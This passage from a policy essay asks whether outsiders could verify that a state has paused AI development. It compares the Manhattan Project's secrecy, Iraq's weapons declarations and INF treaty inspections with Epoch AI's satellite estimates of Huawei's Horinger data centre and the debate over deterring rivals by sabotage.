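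The project needed no revenue, but it needed new appropriations, and its size made them hard to explain. Patterson wrote that members of Congress were hearing about it from their constituents and growing impatient at its cost. One of them was Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman who was used to visiting military sites in search of waste, so it stood out to him when the army would not let him into Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to Edmondson, the refusal made him realise that something unusual was happening there. By February 1945 he was threatening to demand an investigation, and Patterson proposed to satisfy him with a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads.

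Information also leaked. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* reports that security staff handled more than 1,500 cases in which project information reached unauthorised people, most of them apparently by accident. Some alarms were false. In 1943 several ministers in the South preached about the energy in uranium 235, and investigators traced their sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. An outsider who took those sermons for a leak would have been right that a secret project existed, but for the wrong reason.

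Soviet intelligence learned far more than Congress did. *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025) names four spies at the Los Alamos laboratory, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. The role of the fourth, an army technician called Oscar Seborer, came to light only in 2019. In 1944 the project's official historians wrongly wrote that counterintelligence agents had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out (Aftergood, 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*).

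A program hidden from the public may have few secrets from its main rival, but spies are better at showing that a program exists than that it has stopped. Klaus Fuchs could tell the Soviet Union what Los Alamos was building. If the laboratory had closed, he could have reported that too, but he could not have ruled out a second laboratory he had never heard of.

### Iraq's destroyed weapons

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and secretly kept 85 more, according to an inspectors' account published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). It also hid much of its chemical arsenal and all its biological weapons. In March 1992 it admitted having kept weapons back but said it had destroyed them the previous summer, and it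 then had to prove that it no longer had them.

Iraq later told the Security Council that it had kept no written or visual records of destroying its weapons because it had not foreseen having to prove it. The lack of records did little to help inspectors, who could expect it whether Iraq had destroyed the weapons in secret or was still hiding them.

Iraq also lied about the details. It said that it had destroyed 15 missile warheads at Nibai on 9 July 1991, and produced a supporting document. An aerial photograph taken that day showed no warheads and no destruction. UNMOVIC, the UN body that took over the inspections in 1999, reports in its *Summary of the compendium of Iraq’s proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) that Iraq first admitted only to laboratory research on VX, a nerve agent, but after inspectors found evidence that it had done more, it declared that it had made 3.9 tons.

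The inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Iraq without notice, question staff and copy records. Between November 2002 and March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, but its list of unresolved issues did not get shorter, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The inspectors left on 18 March, just before the United States and its allies invaded. The American government had justified the war by claiming that Iraq still had the weapons.

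After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons, judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The group found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production. RFE/RL reported that its head, Charles Duelfer, still told the Senate he could not definitively answer some questions about retained stocks, though he believed Iraq had none.

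Iraq had given up its stockpile but could not prove it, even to inspectors with exceptional powers. This was partly because of its record of deception, so a more honest government might have been believed sooner. The Survey Group also concluded that Saddam Hussein had meant to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended. His restraint was real but probably temporary, as a pause in AI development would be.

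The inspectors were much better at verifying that production had stopped than at accounting for old stocks. UNMOVIC writes that continuous monitoring gave assurance that Iraq had stopped making chemical weapons in 1991 and strongly deterred it from starting again. A halt to AI training is like a halt to production, because inspectors who are present can monitor what the chips are doing from then on. A state's claim to have deleted a dangerous model would be more like Iraq's claims about its old stocks, because the weights fit on ordinary storage devices and a record of deleting one copy can't show that there isn't another.

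### What satellites show at Horinger

A state AI program could operate without customers, but it would still need chips, electricity, buildings and staff. Outsiders can estimate some of these from a distance, as Epoch AI did in November 2026 for a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia.

Horinger is an example of measurement, not of a secret state program. Huawei is a company, land clearing began after an official ceremony, and the local government has announced progress on the buildings.

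In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) started with the cooling equipment. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the size and number of cooling units on a building indicate how much power the computers inside can draw. Buildings in the northern part of the campus looked almost identical to the rest but had far fewer cooling towers, so the researchers concluded that those buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips.

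To tell whether a building was running, analysts looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for the coloured "ghosts" that moving fan blades leave in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated record of the site, also mentions cars parked outside one building.

| Question | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much power can the computers use? | Cooling equipment | 286 megawatts in four buildings |
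| Are the buildings running? | Fans, vapour and parked cars | Three of the four by August 2026 |
| How full are they? | A reported occupancy rate for the wider area | About 76% |
| Which chips do they hold? | Estimates of Huawei's sales, with a four-month delay for installation | About 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B |
| How much computing is that? | Huawei's figures for chip performance | As much as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips |
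| Who uses it, and for what? | Huawei's descriptions of its servers | Probably many users, with much of the site built for large AI models |

The images are direct evidence only for the first two answers. The other answers depend on reports and sales estimates, which are easier to get for a company that sells chips than for a ministry that makes its own.

Epoch AI's estimate of Horinger's computing capacity also has a wide 90% interval, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. The estimate is precise enough to show that the site is far smaller than Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which has about 14 times the capacity, but it would not be enough to enforce a limit of, say, 100,000 H100s per site.

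The purpose of the computing is even harder to establish. Cottier and Bye think the campus serves a diverse set of users and applications. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier study connected with Epoch AI, notes that a machine's location doesn't settle who is using it, since customers can rent many of these machines remotely. Counting a country's data centres can therefore mislead, because some of the work in them may belong to foreigners and some of the country's own work may be done abroad.

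A complete halt might be visible, because idle chips give off less heat and need less cooling. But Epoch AI's record of Horinger has no observation between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026, so a six-month halt could have gone unrecorded. Governments with their own satellites can look more often, but they would still see cooling fans running if a state stopped training AI and used the chips to forecast the weather.

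Construction gives more warning. Epoch AI estimates that buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of the outer shell to nearly full operation. A rival would have a good chance of noticing a new site of that size well before anyone could train a model there. The rival would get no such warning if a state quietly took over an existing commercial data centre, because nothing on the roof would have to change.

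Outsiders also have to find the sites. Epoch AI's public database launched with 13 large American data centres, which held only about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The owners of those sites were not trying to hide them. Epoch AI has since added others, including Horinger.

### Watching a rival in order to stop it

States also have spies, intercepted messages and better satellites, and some strategists expect them to use these to keep each other's AI programs in check. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In it, if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, and the fear of sabotage discourages states from trying.

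Rivals can sabotage a program only if they know what to target and when. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they will know this. Chips and data centres are easiest to count, but he thinks they are unreliable measures of progress because a better algorithm can make up for less hardware. Progress may also come too suddenly, or in too many laboratories at once, for intelligence agencies to follow.

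Arnold describes two ways the United States could misjudge China's AI progress. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was pulling ahead in AI, when it was actually preparing a national cloud computing service. That mistake could provoke an unnecessary attack. The United States might also miss a powerful new kind of model, which could leave it facing a rival it could no longer stop.

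His main example of a missed advance is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials. But DeepSeek is a company, and it released R1 to the public. The episode is evidence that governments can misjudge a rival's AI, but not that they misjudge secret state programs more often than commercial ones.

A state might reveal its progress on purpose, because a capability can deter rivals only if they know about it. But the threat of sabotage gives the state a reason to hide its progress. Arnold expects a threatened state to spread false information that understates its progress. The state could also wait to reveal its capability until the system was finished and well protected. It would then be most secretive during development, when a rival that had paused would most need to know what it was doing.

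Arnold's other worry is that spying on a program to monitor it looks much like spying to copy it. The history of Los Alamos supports this concern, since spies there helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb by 1949. If a state finds foreign agents in its AI program, it may tighten security even if the agents were only checking whether the program had paused.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of the proposal by restating its premise that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. That premise may well be true, but it makes Arnold's objection more serious. If states will act on what they see anyway, poor information is dangerous whether or not anyone adopts the proposal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* adds that the proposal doesn't make clear which AI work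 should trigger sabotage, and that rivals could not monitor the limits.

### Inspection by treaty

States can also agree to let inspectors in. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each side sent inspectors to watch the other destroy missiles and to visit its bases at short notice. For 13 years, each also kept inspectors at the gates of a missile factory in the other country to check what came out.

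Although neither missile program had customers, each side could confirm that the other was disarming. It helped that both governments declared their missiles before destroying them in front of inspectors, whereas Iraq destroyed its hidden weapons first and declared them later. A state that wanted credit for an AI pause would do well to invite inspectors before it stopped anything, so that they could see the chips running and then see them stop.

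Missiles were easier to inspect than AI would be. They are large, and because the treaty banned the whole class, finding even one proved a violation. During a pause in frontier training, a state could still use the same chips for permitted work, so finding them in use would not prove a violation.

The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. By then neither side had a right to inspections that might have helped settle the dispute.

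### Where companies and states differ

The clearest difference between companies and states is that outsiders can test a company's products. A program that releases nothing offers no such check.

Another difference is that a government can give orders to a company in its territory, but a major power has to consent to inspection. Iraq accepted inspectors with wide powers only after losing a war.

State programs and AI companies differ only somewhat in their financial constraints. A state program doesn't need sales, but Manhattan Project officials had to keep going back to Congress for money, and a finance ministry can cut a secret program that shows no results. The largest AI companies could operate on their reserves alone for a year or more.

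State programs leave almost the same physical traces as companies. Epoch AI's method works the same way for a ministry's data centre as for Huawei's if the ministry builds above ground and uses similar cooling.

Many state programs would also depend on companies. In 1945, Patterson assured suspicious congressmen that some of the country's most capable industrial firms were running the work as contractors. A government that bought chips, rented data centres or adapted a commercial model would have more people to keep quiet than one that did everything itself.

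A company can also closely resemble a secret state program. Safe Superintelligence went two years without a product, and Google could fund hidden research with advertising revenue. If a government hired such a company to build a model for officials only, outsiders could learn almost nothing about that work from the company's other products.
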